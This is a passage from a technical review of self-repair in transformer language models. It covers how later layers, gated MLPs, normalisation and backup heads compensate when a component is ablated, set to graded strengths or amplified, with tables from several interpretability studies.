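The results don't refute every version of propose and reject. The previous layer's output has nearly twice as many strongly amplified directions as the output from another token, so the next layer may amplify parts of it preferentially. The tests also compare whole vectors, so they could miss a layer that selectively removes one feature while damping the complete vector by an ordinary amount. Testing for that would require a way to identify individual features. The general account has direct experimental support, but the selective one is so far an untested interpretation.

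### Removing the damping by retraining

Dam and Gopalakrishnan then tested whether closed gates cause the opposition. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the negative output of its closed gates to zero. A control model started from the same weights and trained on the same text, but kept its normal gates. They repeated the comparison with three different orderings of the text.

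| | Cosine between neighbours | Damping of previous output |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | −0.184 | 0.336 |
| Control | −0.170 | 0.320 |
| Negative output removed | +0.021 | −0.002 |

The damping and the opposition both disappeared, and neither returned by other means during the last 118 million tokens. The model became worse at predicting text, with a loss 0.165 nats higher than the control's. Llama-3.2-1B gave a similar result in a single run: its cosine went from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in the control, and its loss was 0.341 nats higher.

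The altered models performed worse, but a separate test on all ten gated models suggests that not all damage weakens the opposition. Setting the smallest half of the gate activations to zero, most of them from closed gates, reduced the average damping to 74–89% of its normal value. Zeroing open gates at random until the loss rose by the same amount left the damping at 98–102%.

A model trained without the negative output from the start may not need it. Small models of 51 million parameters trained this way had 32% of the usual damping and predicted text equally well. However, none of the small models, including those with normal gates, showed opposition between layers. The choice of gate therefore affects damping, but these results do not show what would happen to the opposition in a larger model trained without the negative output.

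### What general damping means for rescaling

This kind of damping behaves much like proportional opposition. The next table applies the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the earlier layer's normal output set to 1. It omits the attention term because that term is close to zero, and the values at 0.5 and 1.5 assume the response is exactly linear.

| Scale factor | Next MLP's output in that direction | Sum of both | Change from normal |
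|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.15 | 0.15 | −0.72 |
| 0.5 | +0.01 | 0.51 | −0.36 |
| 1 | −0.13 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.27 | 1.23 | +0.36 |

A forecast that leaves out the next MLP would predict changes of −1, −0.5 and +0.5, overstating each by the same proportion. This part of the shortfall can occur without a backup component, and measuring the local slope would account for most of it.

The size of the correction depends on the architecture. Along an average direction, the MLP layers of the ten gated models cancelled between 15% and 46% of their input. In two versions of Llama-2-7B that other developers had converted to ReLU gates, the average correction was only 11% of the original's, though their retraining differed in other ways too. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that activates only a few of its MLP blocks for each token, the layers cancelled about 6% of their input on average, and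 neighbouring layers reinforced each other throughout.

Even within one model, individual directions can differ greatly from the average. Between 22% and 38% of directions grew instead of shrinking. In every gated model, at least one direction in twenty grew by a third or more, and at least one in twenty shrank by 77% or more. *No Free Swap* (2026) measured each layer's strongest response to a small change in any direction. In GPT-2 Medium, only one layer had a strongest response smaller than the change itself on every input tested. In Pythia-410M, the strongest response rose from about 1.0 times the size of the change at layer 12 to 12.3 times at layer 23. A component that writes mainly in one of the amplified directions could have a larger effect than its direct effect predicts.

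This spread also means that multiplying the average across several layers can give the wrong result. Suppose, with invented values, that half of a component's output lies in a direction that each later layer cancels completely, and the other half in a direction that each layer increases by 50%. After one layer, 75% of the output remains on average. After two, the first half is still gone and the second has grown to 2.25 times its original size, so the average is about 112%. Multiplying 75% by itself would give 56%.

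These percentages also describe lengths in the residual stream, not logits, and they come from early and middle layers. The heads that contribute most to an answer tend to be in later layers, where neighbouring layers oppose each other less. The next MLP may also respond unusually to the direction through which a component affects the answer. More specific opposition, such as from copy-suppression heads or from neurons that counter an earlier neuron on true-or-false statements, can add to the general damping. Predicting a particular component's effect on a logit therefore still requires measuring how that logit changes with the component's strength.

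## Setting a component to graded strengths

A normal run and an ablation give only two points on a response curve. Ahmad and colleagues measured more by setting one or two influential neurons in four models to a range of strengths and recording how individual later units responded. They concluded that self-repair occurs because certain later units always oppose the earlier neuron in proportion to its signal, and an ablation releases that opposition rather than triggering a reaction to damage. If they are right, a single slope describes each unit's response over some range of strengths.

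### The true-or-false task

The models classify statements as true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" (an invented pair). For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. The score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, each averaged over several spellings such as "true" and "True".

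They identified one neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two each in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, that account for much of the verdict, and they call these neurons the core. Setting the core to its activation on the twin lowered the score, summed over both statements, by 53% to 57%. In Llama it fell from 7.8 to 3.7 logits. Later units could still change in response, so this is the drop that remained after any compensation.

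The researchers expressed the core's strength as a dose, where +1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the twin's value. They tested doses of +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −3, −5 and −7. Doses from −1 to +1 keep the neuron between its values on the two statements, which is the natural range for the pair. The three lowest doses push the neuron well past its value on the twin.

### Measuring a later unit inside the altered model

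The later units are mostly single neurons, along with some single directions in the output of an attention head or MLP layer. To measure what one of them contributes at a given dose, the researchers used a nested intervention:

1. Set the core to the dose on one statement, run the model and record the score.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the twin, run the model and record the later unit's activation.
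3. Return to the original statement with the core still at that dose, but give the later unit the activation recorded on the twin.
4. Subtract the new score from the score in step 1.

The unit's contribution to the right verdict is the number of logits by which the score falls in step 3. If the score rises by 0.5, the contribution is −0.5. The core has the same dose in both runs, so its own effect cancels out. Unlike a direct effect, this contribution includes the unit's effects through later components.

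The researchers chose the later units from the model's weights alone, by looking for units that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". Most earlier studies instead selected units for their response to an ablation. Of the units chosen from the weights, 81 come after a core neuron and could therefore respond to it.

### A straight line for each unit

Within the natural range, a simple equation describes most of these units:

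contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core favours neither verdict, and γ (gamma) is the slope. If γ is negative, the unit opposes the core, so its contribution rises as the core weakens; if γ is positive, the unit reinforces the core and its contribution falls. "Own" can differ between true and false statements, but γ is the same for both.

For example, neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen has an average "own" of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The equation gives a contribution of −2.95 in the normal run, close to the measured −2.87, and −1.79 at dose 0. Neutralising the core therefore removes 1.16 logits of the neuron's opposition to the answer and leaves the 1.79 that don't depend on the core. Among the units for which this share could be calculated, the core accounted for a median of 39% of the normal contribution. How strongly a unit opposes the answer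 in the normal run is therefore a poor guide to how much it can repair.

The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 units. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. The units were chosen for their vocabulary, so this ratio may not hold for the rest of the model.

The researchers fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance at these new doses, and the typical error was 9% of a unit's range. This is a fairly easy test, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones and many smooth curves would pass close to the right values. A slightly curved line had about a sixth of the squared error. But allowing for the curve typically changed the slopes by less than 3%, so a straight line is a good approximation within the natural range.

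Some of the responses are large enough to matter for the final score. At dose −1, one Gemma neuron restored 17% of the loss on true statements and 25% on false ones. The pretrained versions of all four models show the same kind of response, so instruction tuning didn't create it.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and each prompt's twin was the same sentence with the names swapped. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded linearly, and all seven opposed the core. Copy-suppression head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded.

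The remaining head, 11.10, had a curved response. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 together with the core, the response became linear and its slope almost quadrupled. Head 10.7 had evidently been absorbing much of 11.10's response. A unit's slope therefore depends on which other units are free to respond.

### The link to the weights

A slope could reflect the experiment's setup rather than a lasting property of the model. To check, the researchers used the model's weights to measure how closely the direction that the core writes matches the directions that the later unit reads, relative to 2,000 random units in the same layer. Better-matched units tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models (1 would mean an identical ranking).

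Ahmad and colleagues note that the match ranks the slopes but doesn't give their size or distinguish opposition from reinforcement. It also misses any influence that works by changing where a head attends. Because the match tracks a unit's contribution in the normal run about as well as it tracks the slope, they don't claim that the weights reveal the slope on its own.

### Translating a scale factor into a dose

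A scale factor multiplies a neuron's activation, whereas a dose places the activation relative to its values on a pair of statements. If the activation is a on the current statement and b on the twin, then

dose = 1 + 2 × (s − 1) × a / (a − b)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the true statement and 0.5 on the false one.

| Scale factor | Activation on true statement | Dose | Activation on false statement | Dose |
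|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.67 | 0 | +1.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.125 | +1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.25 | +1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3 | +2.33 | 0.75 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | +3.67 | 1 | +0.33 |

On the true statement, the natural range covers scale factors from 0.25 to 1. Halving the neuron stays within this range, but removing it goes past the twin's value, and doubling it gives a dose of +3.67. The researchers tested no dose above +1.

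The direction reverses on the false statement, where the neuron is normally weaker. Turning it up there moves it towards its value on the true statement, and doubling it gives a dose of +0.33. So the equation can cover some up-scaling, but only where this weakens the signal for the right verdict, because the experiment never strengthened that signal beyond normal.

The same scale factor can also be a mild change for one pair and an extreme one for another. If the neuron's activation on the false statement were 1.8 instead of 0.5, removing it on the true statement would give a dose of −19. Removal stays within the natural range only if the two activations have opposite signs or the twin's activation is zero.

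Because the nested intervention compares a later unit's activation on the two statements, that unit's contribution would follow a simpler relation, own + γ × s, if later units responded only to the gap between the core's two activations. Scaling the core by s on both statements multiplies this gap by s, just as a dose of s would. But scaling also moves the midpoint between the core's activations, from 1.25 to 2.5 when s = 2, and the experiment always kept the midpoint fixed.

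### Past the natural range

Removing a component can put it below −1, so the units' responses in that range matter. Ahmad and colleagues report that these responses level off, and that only ten of the 68 units stay on their fitted lines beyond −1. But for some of the strongest opposing units, the response first becomes steeper. The table compares the measured contributions of two neurons, averaged over true and false statements, with their fitted lines.

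| Dose | Qwen neuron, measured | Line | Mistral neuron, measured | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.87 | −2.95 | −2.01 | −2.06 |
| −1 | −0.51 | −0.63 | −1.55 | −1.64 |
| −3 | +3.08 | +1.70 | +0.22 | −1.23 |
| −5 | +4.20 | +4.02 | +0.76 | −0.81 |
| −7 | +4.37 | +6.34 | +0.55 | −0.39 |

The effect of the Mistral neuron (number 13669 in layer 31) changes little within the natural range, then switches from opposing the verdict to supporting it between strengths of −1 and −3. A slope measured near normal strength would badly underestimate the response to a removal that puts the neuron in that region. This is also the only influential unit whose line predicted effects at the half doses no better than the unit's average did.

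### From single units to the whole output

The model's output may not change linearly with dose even if individual units do. This table gives the score at each dose, summed over the two statements in a pair.

| Dose | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| −1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| −3 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| −5 | −6.8 | −5.6 | −15.8 | −10.5 |
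| −7 | −12.3 | −7.1 | −23.4 | −15.9 |

In all four models, the score falls faster between doses −1 and −3 than between +1 and −1. Beyond −3 the fall slows, except in Llama. At dose −7, a straight line through the scores at +1 and −1 would predict −8.6 for Llama and −11.0 for Gemma, but the true scores were −12.3 and −7.1. The scores at +1 and −1 also don't show whether the output is linear between them.

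The units' lines don't add up to the output, partly because the researchers measured each contribution with the other units free to respond. The contributions of units that affect one another, as heads 10.7 and 11.10 do, can't simply be summed. The 81 units are also only a small part of each model.

The two core neurons in a model don't act independently either, so their joint effect on the later units isn't the sum of their separate effects. In Mistral, setting both to a dose moved the opposing units by more than that sum at doses −1 and −3. The researchers suggest that when only one core neuron changes, the other still carries part of the signal. In Gemma, the joint effect was larger than either separate effect but smaller than their sum (0.43 against 0.47 logits at dose −1, and 0.74 against 0.94 at dose −3). Adding slopes measured for one core neuron at a time can therefore underestimate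 or overestimate the effect of changing both.

### Scaling the name movers between 0 and 1

Gong and colleagues tested intermediate scale factors more directly. They scaled the output of the three name movers in GPT-2 small and measured the logit difference at each step. They also measured how much further it fell when they removed a backup head. The forecast in the table uses the name movers' direct effect of 2.52 logits.

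| Scale factor | Logit difference | Fall from normal | Forecast fall | Further fall without a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.583 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 2.502 | 0.081 | 0.63 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | 0.142 | 1.26 | 0.076 |
| 0.25 | 2.398 | 0.185 | 1.89 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 2.357 | 0.226 | 2.52 | 0.104 |

The direct effect overestimates the loss about ninefold at half strength and elevenfold at removal. The response is also curved, since the first quarter of the reduction causes a loss of 0.081 logits and the last quarter only 0.041. Extrapolating linearly from the first quarter would predict a loss of 0.324 logits at removal, which is 43% too high.

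The compensation is much closer to a straight line than the remaining loss. The rest of the model offsets 87% of the direct effect lost in the first quarter and about 93% of that lost in the last. When compensation is nearly complete, the remaining loss is a small difference between two large quantities, so a slight bend in the compensation can produce a pronounced bend in the output.

Other graded experiments suggest a gradual response. Scaling a whole layer produced a nearly linear response in the next layer, both in cosine and in the amount the MLP cancelled. Rushing and Nanda added multiples of a GPT-2 Medium head's output to its own input, and the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the multiple.

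Some studies use intermediate strengths without measuring compensation. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) include a control that multiplies the strongest directions in weight matrices by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They measure damage by the fall in benchmark scores, so they can't separate what the model lost from what later components restored.

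### Does controlling the dose remove the noise?

Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism unlikely because self-repair varied so much between tokens. Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is one mechanism and attribute much of the apparent noise to uneven doses. In their measurements, mean ablation gave an average dose near 0, but the dose was as far as 5.1 from 0 on some pairs. In GPT-2, mean ablation put name mover 9.6 outside the natural range on 40% of pairs and name mover 9.9 on only 8%.

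However, the fitted lines describe averages over hundreds of pairs, and individual prompts can still vary considerably at a fixed dose. The published averages and their t-values (each average divided by its standard error) give a rough estimate of this variation. For the featured Gemma neuron on true statements at dose −1, the estimated standard deviation across pairs is about 0.16 logits, which is small compared with the neuron's average shift of 1.9 from the normal run. For the featured Mistral neuron on false statements, the estimate is about 0.6 logits, while the average shift is only 0.8.

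Ahmad and colleagues also didn't test the dose explanation on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda had found the noise. The slopes could still be fixed there, but the repairing neurons change from token to token, so a forecaster would need a different set of slopes for each kind of prediction.

Final normalisation is another difficulty for the single-mechanism account, because it compensates without any later unit opposing the core. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% to it, but this figure and the earlier estimate of around 30% measure different things. The 4.5% describes how much normalisation alone would change one later unit's contribution. For the Qwen neuron on true statements at dose −7, normalisation multiplies every direct contribution by 0.89. This would change −2.86 to about −2.55, a shift of 0.31 logits, which is about 4.5% of the measured shift of 6.94. The measured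 contribution also changed from negative to positive, which normalisation alone can't cause.

The 30% figure instead compares the repair of a token's whole logit with the direct effect of a removed head. Normalisation can have little effect on one unit's contribution but a larger effect on the output. On false statements in Gemma at dose −1, normalisation multiplies the whole score by 1.08. Without that increase, the remaining score of 2.80 would have been about 2.59, so normalisation restored roughly 8% of the loss.

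Ahmad and colleagues also say that their result doesn't carry over to deletion, which usually shrinks the residual stream. The result is therefore evidence of constant opposition in later units, but it doesn't show that this opposition explains all self-repair.

### Constant opposition or a backup that switches on?

Constant opposition can make a unit look like one of the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an "own" of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. In the normal run these almost cancel, and the neuron contributes only +0.002. At dose 0 it contributes +0.095, so an experimenter who compared only these two points would see what looks like an inactive neuron switching on.

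The table compares its fitted line with an invented backup that does nothing until the dose falls below +0.5.

| Dose | Mistral neuron's fitted line | Invented backup |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −0.09 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The Mistral neuron and the backup both look dormant in the normal run and equally active at dose 0. A test at partial strength distinguishes them, because the Mistral neuron responds to even a small change in the core. Nobody has tested doses above +1, but if the line continued there, the Mistral neuron would start to push against the verdict, while the backup would stay inactive.

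The graded measurements favour constant opposition in the cases examined so far. In the name-mover experiment, removing a backup caused a loss of 0.047 logits when the name movers were at normal strength, nearly half the loss when they had been removed. The loss grew in almost equal steps as the name movers were weakened, with no sign of a threshold.

But a dose changes only the part of the core's output that differs between the twins, while removing the core also removes the part they share. Doses would therefore not reveal a backup that responds to the loss of the shared part. This may matter on the name task, where McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads responded mainly to parts of the name movers' output other than the direction that promotes "Mary".

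The sizes of the responses also suggest that the dose experiment does not capture the full response. The slopes of the five backup heads that follow the line add up to about 0.3 logits, whereas Gong and colleagues saw the backups' direct contribution rise by 1.11 logits after full removal. The comparison is loose because the removal experiment took out three name movers instead of adjusting two, covered a slightly different set of backups and measured direct effects. The gap could come from these differences, a response to the shared output, or a steeper response outside the natural range.

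Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with almost no slope in the intact model could still become active after an ablation, and that their results don't rule this out.

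## Scaling a component above its normal strength

Compensation that reduces the loss from weakening a component may also limit the gain from strengthening it. This depends on whether the compensation comes from components that oppose its output or from backups that take over when it weakens. Few experiments can show which happens, because most researchers who multiply a component's output by more than 1 record only the model's answer, not how later components respond.

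The experiments that measure a response above normal strength measure it inside the model. Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution and found that the next layer opposed it more. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a nearly linear response at a factor of 1.5. On the name task, McDougall and colleagues found that the negative name movers attended more to "Mary" as the name mover's signal grew. All three results suggest that later components would damp a gain, but none of the experiments measured the damping in logits.

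### Feeding a head its own output

Rushing and Nanda tested how a head reacts when its own job already seems to be done:

1. Run the model on some text and record the head's output and its direct effect on the correct next token.
2. Run the model again, but add the recorded output, multiplied by 1, 3 or 5, to the residual stream that the head reads.
3. Compare the head's new direct effect with the old one.

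Adding three times the output of head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium lowered the direct effect, and the drop was proportional to the multiple. Rushing and Nanda call this a self-repressing head and suggest that its output signals that the task is complete.

The experiment imitates a case in which an earlier head has already written the same thing to the residual stream. It therefore suggests that when two heads do the same job, amplifying the earlier one would make the later one do less. Amplifying the head itself is different, because multiplying its output by 3 leaves its own input unchanged: a head reads the residual stream before it writes to it. The experiment doesn't show how much of any gain from amplifying head 1 of layer 21 would remain, because that depends on the components after it.

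Normalisation may also cause part of the drop. Each attention layer normalises the residual stream first, so a large added vector shrinks everything else in the head's input. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from this shrinking.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because some heads react the opposite way. When researchers add more of a self-reinforcing head's own output to its input, the head's direct effect rises in proportion. Other heads seem to mix the two responses. Rushing and Nanda illustrate self-repression with a single head and don't say how common each type is.

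Later heads could therefore either reduce or increase the effect of scaling up an earlier head. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 logit, so doubling its output should raise the score by 1, and a later head with the same function normally adds 0.5. If the doubling reduces the later head's contribution to 0.2, the score rises by only 0.7. If the later head is self-reinforcing and its contribution grows to 0.8, the score rises by 1.3.

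### Cultural-binding heads at factors from 0 to 3

Floro and Benedetto's experiment on cultural-binding heads provides the most complete response curves on both sides of normal strength. They asked the model which of two people should do something connected with a cultural item, and offered a third answer that treats both people equally. They measured binding strength, which is the increase in the model's log-odds of picking a person when one of the two belongs to the item's culture.

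The factor applies only to the part of a head's output that comes from that person's tokens attending to the item. The table gives the percentage change in binding strength from normal.

| Model | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | −23 | −9 | +8 | +9 |
| Mistral-7B, base | −9 | −2 | +13 | +10 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | −13 | −5 | +5 | +7 |
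| Gemma-2-9B, base | −14 | −6 | +6 | +9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −16 | −5 | +2 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −14 | −5 | +9 | +2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instruction-tuned | −12 | −6 | +8 | +11 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, base | −17 | −11 | +4 | +3 |

Measurements below normal strength are a poor guide to the effect of doubling a component. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, binding strength rose by 9 points when the scaling factor increased from 0.5 to 1. Linear extrapolation to a factor of 2 predicts a further gain of 18 points, but the measured gain was 8. The same calculation overestimates the gain in six of the eight models. It is about right for base Llama (10 points predicted, 9 measured) and far too low for base Mistral-7B (4 predicted, 13 measured).

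The curves usually start to flatten before the heads reach normal strength. In six models, scaling the heads from 0 to 0.5 times their normal strength strengthens the binding more than scaling them from 0.5 to 1. A mechanism that starts only when a head exceeds its normal strength therefore can't explain all of the flattening. The percentages for the base models should be read with some caution, because their normal binding strength is only 0.04 to 0.19, compared with 0.91 to 3.45 in the instruction-tuned models.

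The heads lie between 20% and 38% of the way through each model, so most layers come after them and could counteract an increase in their strength. Floro and Benedetto didn't measure these later layers. They mention self-repair as a reason why removing the heads may understate their contribution, but they don't use it to explain the flattening.

One proposed explanation for Llama is that the heads do more to retrieve a cultural association than to determine whether it is relevant. Removing the heads' contribution from the instruction-tuned version weakened its response to a direct question about the association by 31%, but its binding strength by only 16%. Amplifying the heads might therefore strengthen retrieval without improving how the model selects when to use the association. This is a plausible alternative to compensation, but the available measurements can't distinguish the two explanations.

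The researchers also tested a scaling factor of 5 on written answers from the four instruction-tuned models. The table shows the change from normal accuracy, in percentage points. The correct answer is the associated person for cultural questions and equal treatment of both people for neutral questions.

| Model | Cultural, factor 3 | Cultural, factor 5 | Neutral, factor 3 | Neutral, factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
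| Mistral-7B | +2.4 | +3.1 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +2.2 | +4.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +2.2 | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +2.2 | +3.0 | −0.8 | −1.9 |

Accuracy on cultural questions kept rising up to a scaling factor of 5, so these models were still responding to the heads at a factor of 3. The stronger scaling also made the models pick a person when neither had a special claim. A forecast that covers only the intended effect would miss this harm, which in Llama was larger than the benefit.

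### Amplifying a head that has not learned its job

Scaling a component by a large factor can have little effect even when later components don't cancel the change. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia models early in training, when they tend to complete the Mary-and-John sentences with the repeated name. In the fully trained models, one head does much to suppress that name. Dahiya and Blondin multiplied this head's output in the early models to test whether it was already suppressing the name, but too weakly.

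The table gives the results for Pythia-160M. Each "extra copy" adds the head's normal output once more, so scaling by a factor of 4 adds three extra copies.

| Scale factor | Logit difference | Change from normal | Change per extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.753 | 0 | – |
| 2 | −0.744 | +0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4 | −0.720 | +0.033 | 0.011 |
| 8 | −0.655 | +0.098 | 0.014 |
| 16 | −0.535 | +0.218 | 0.015 |

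Even at a factor of 16, the model preferred the right name on 36.3% of prompts, up from 31.7% but still below chance. In Pythia-410M, the same factor raised the logit difference from −0.702 to −0.590, and accuracy was 32.7%.

The effect is small, but it doesn't level off. Each extra copy helps slightly more at high factors than at low ones, whereas growing opposition would make each copy help less. The effect is small because the head had little useful output to amplify. Early in Pythia-160M's training, it directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name, compared with 93% at the end.

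Another experiment makes cancellation by later layers an even less likely explanation. Dahiya and Blondin took the head's output from the finished Pythia-160M and inserted it into the early model. The logit difference rose by 0.583, more than twice the gain from multiplying the early output by 16. A similarly large output from another head raised it by only 0.013. The early model's later layers therefore did not fully cancel a suitable output. The researchers did not measure how those layers responded, so partial damping is still possible.

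### Amplifying many heads slightly

Smaller factors can have a large effect when they apply to many heads. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, amplified two groups of heads in three models that answer questions about images. Perception heads are in early layers and direct at least 22% to 30% of their attention to the image, depending on the model. Reasoning heads are in layers beyond the first few and direct at most 1% of their attention to the image.

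The team multiplied the output of perception heads by 1.16 to 1.20 and that of reasoning heads by 1.30 to 1.40. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points across five benchmarks. This average may be somewhat inflated, because the team used results from some of the same benchmarks to choose which layers to include.

The two groups' separate effects don't predict their joint effect. The table gives three examples, in percentage points of accuracy.

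| Model and benchmark | Perception heads only | Reasoning heads only | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL, MathVista | +5.7 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +6.3 |
| Ocean-R1, SEED-Bench | +0.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +6.8 |
| R1-Onevision, MathVision | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 | +5.6 |

In Kimi-VL, amplifying either group gives almost all of the benefit of amplifying both. In R1-Onevision, amplifying the reasoning heads alone does harm, but amplifying both groups helps. These differences are larger than the reported spread of each score, about 0.5 to 1.6 points.

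Lu and colleagues justify their method by, in effect, making the simplest forecast for each head and summing the forecasts. If that sum were accurate, amplifying useful heads would always help, and amplifying both groups would have an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. The results for R1-Onevision fit neither prediction, unless its reasoning heads were unhelpful on that benchmark to begin with. This is possible because the team chose the heads by where they attend rather than by what they contribute.

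The team did not freeze or measure later components. Benchmark accuracy is also several steps removed from a component's direct effect, because these models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and a small change in one early word can alter everything that follows. The failure of additivity is therefore a reason for caution when forecasting the effect of amplification, but it doesn't measure self-repair.

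### What steering experiments add

Many researchers strengthen a behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, with the same strength on every prompt. Multiplying a head's output is different because that output changes with the prompt. On some prompts it may be close to zero, and doubling it then adds almost nothing.

Scaling a single neuron can have the same effect as adding a vector, because the neuron always writes along the same direction. If its activation is 2, adding 10 more units of that direction is the same as multiplying its activation by 6. This equivalence fails in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 because of their extra normalisation step. It also fails when the neuron's activation is zero, since no scale factor can reproduce the added vector.

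Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering requires a large added vector because the next layer removes part of it, but can remove only a limited amount. They cite earlier work that had to set a feature (a direction that represents a concept) to as much as ten times its highest natural value. They propose steering along directions that the next layer doesn't oppose, but they haven't tested this.

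The suggestion is reasonable, but opposition from one layer seems too weak to explain a factor of ten. Dam and Gopalakrishnan estimate that in Llama 3.1 8B the next layer removes about a third of an increase, so offsetting it requires a vector about 1.5 times as large. Several layers that each removed a third could require a much larger vector, but the response varies so much between directions that this can't be inferred from the average. Steering may also need a large vector because the behaviour doesn't change until the vector makes up a substantial part of the stream.

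Liu measured such a threshold with neurons that switch a model between two ways of responding. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply two numbers when the prompt asks it to add them. The model kept adding at low doses, then switched sharply when the alignment between the stream and the neuron's output direction reached about 0.3. By the saturation formula given earlier, the added vector was then about 0.3 times as long as the original stream. A neuron in Qwen3-4B switched answers from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts tested, and Liu puts the threshold for such language switches at a similar alignment.

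When the added vector is large enough, the model's text breaks down into repetition or nonsense. For the arithmetic neuron, this began at an alignment of about 0.75, when the added vector was slightly longer than the stream. Liu also tested 24 randomly chosen neurons in each of several models, and detected the breakdown by a drop in the variety of word pairs. In five Qwen and Llama models, the text broke down on average when the added vector was about 1.4 to 1.65 times as long as the stream. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector 0.31 times as long as the stream was enough.

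A plot of the arithmetic neuron's success against its dose would therefore be flat at first, then rise steeply, and finally fall. A threshold for switching would be enough to explain the flat start and steep rise, and a general breakdown would explain the fall, even if no later component opposed the neuron. The flat start could still be mistaken for compensation, and the fall for strong opposition.

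### Why a response curve can flatten

At least five things can make a component's effect level off as its scale factor rises, and more than one may occur in the same experiment.

- Later components may oppose the increase. Their own contributions to the score should then fall as the scale factor rises. The closed gates of MLP layers provide one general source of such opposition, and copy-suppression heads provide a more specific one.
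- Normalisation may reduce the gain, both at the end of the model and at the input of each later layer.
- Attention may saturate. Suppose a later head chooses between two names, and the amplified component raises its preference for "Mary" from 2 to 4 and then to 6. Its attention to "Mary" goes from 88% to 98% and then to 99.8%, so the second increase has almost no effect.
- The score may have a ceiling. If the model already gives the right answer on 99% of prompts, accuracy can rise by only one more point. Probabilities have the same problem.
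- The text may be breaking down in general. In that case, performance on unrelated prompts should also get worse, and a random vector of similar length may do comparable damage.

Attention saturation can also steepen a curve. If an opposing head's attention saturates, its opposition stops growing, so it offsets less of any further increase in the amplified component. A curve can therefore bend upwards at high scaling factors even if opposition is strong at lower ones.

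Each cause needs a different correction. If normalisation is responsible, a forecaster can calculate much of its effect from the length and direction of the component's output. To correct for opposition from later components, the forecaster has to measure or model those components. If the score has reached a ceiling, the component may still be changing the logits as predicted, and the forecaster only needs a different score.

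### Repeating the test with later components held fixed

The most informative control is to scale the component again while holding every later component at its normal output. For each scale factor, this gives three values to compare:

1. The simplest forecast, which holds final normalisation fixed too.
2. The change in the score when the later components are fixed but the model recalculates final normalisation.
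3. The change in the score when everything is free to respond.

The second value differs from the forecast only because of final normalisation. The third differs from the second because later components respond, and this difference includes any further change in normalisation that their response causes. Rushing and Nanda made this kind of comparison for removed heads, but none of the amplification experiments described above includes it.

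The table shows invented results for a head with a direct effect of 1 logit.

| Scale factor | Simplest forecast | Only normalisation free | Everything free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.6 |

Removing the head and doubling it both have less effect than forecast, but mostly for different reasons. When the head is removed, normalisation restores 0.1 logits and later components restore 0.6. When it is doubled, normalisation takes away 0.3 logits and later components take away only 0.1. This head would have backups that compensate for its removal, but later components would do little to counter an increase. The final column alone would not show this difference.

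Further measurements can break down the later components' share of the response. Recording each component's direct effect at every scale factor shows which ones counteract the change. Recording where later heads attend shows whether any are close to saturation. Fixing the size that each later layer uses to normalise its input at its value from the unscaled run tests how much of the response comes from normalisation.

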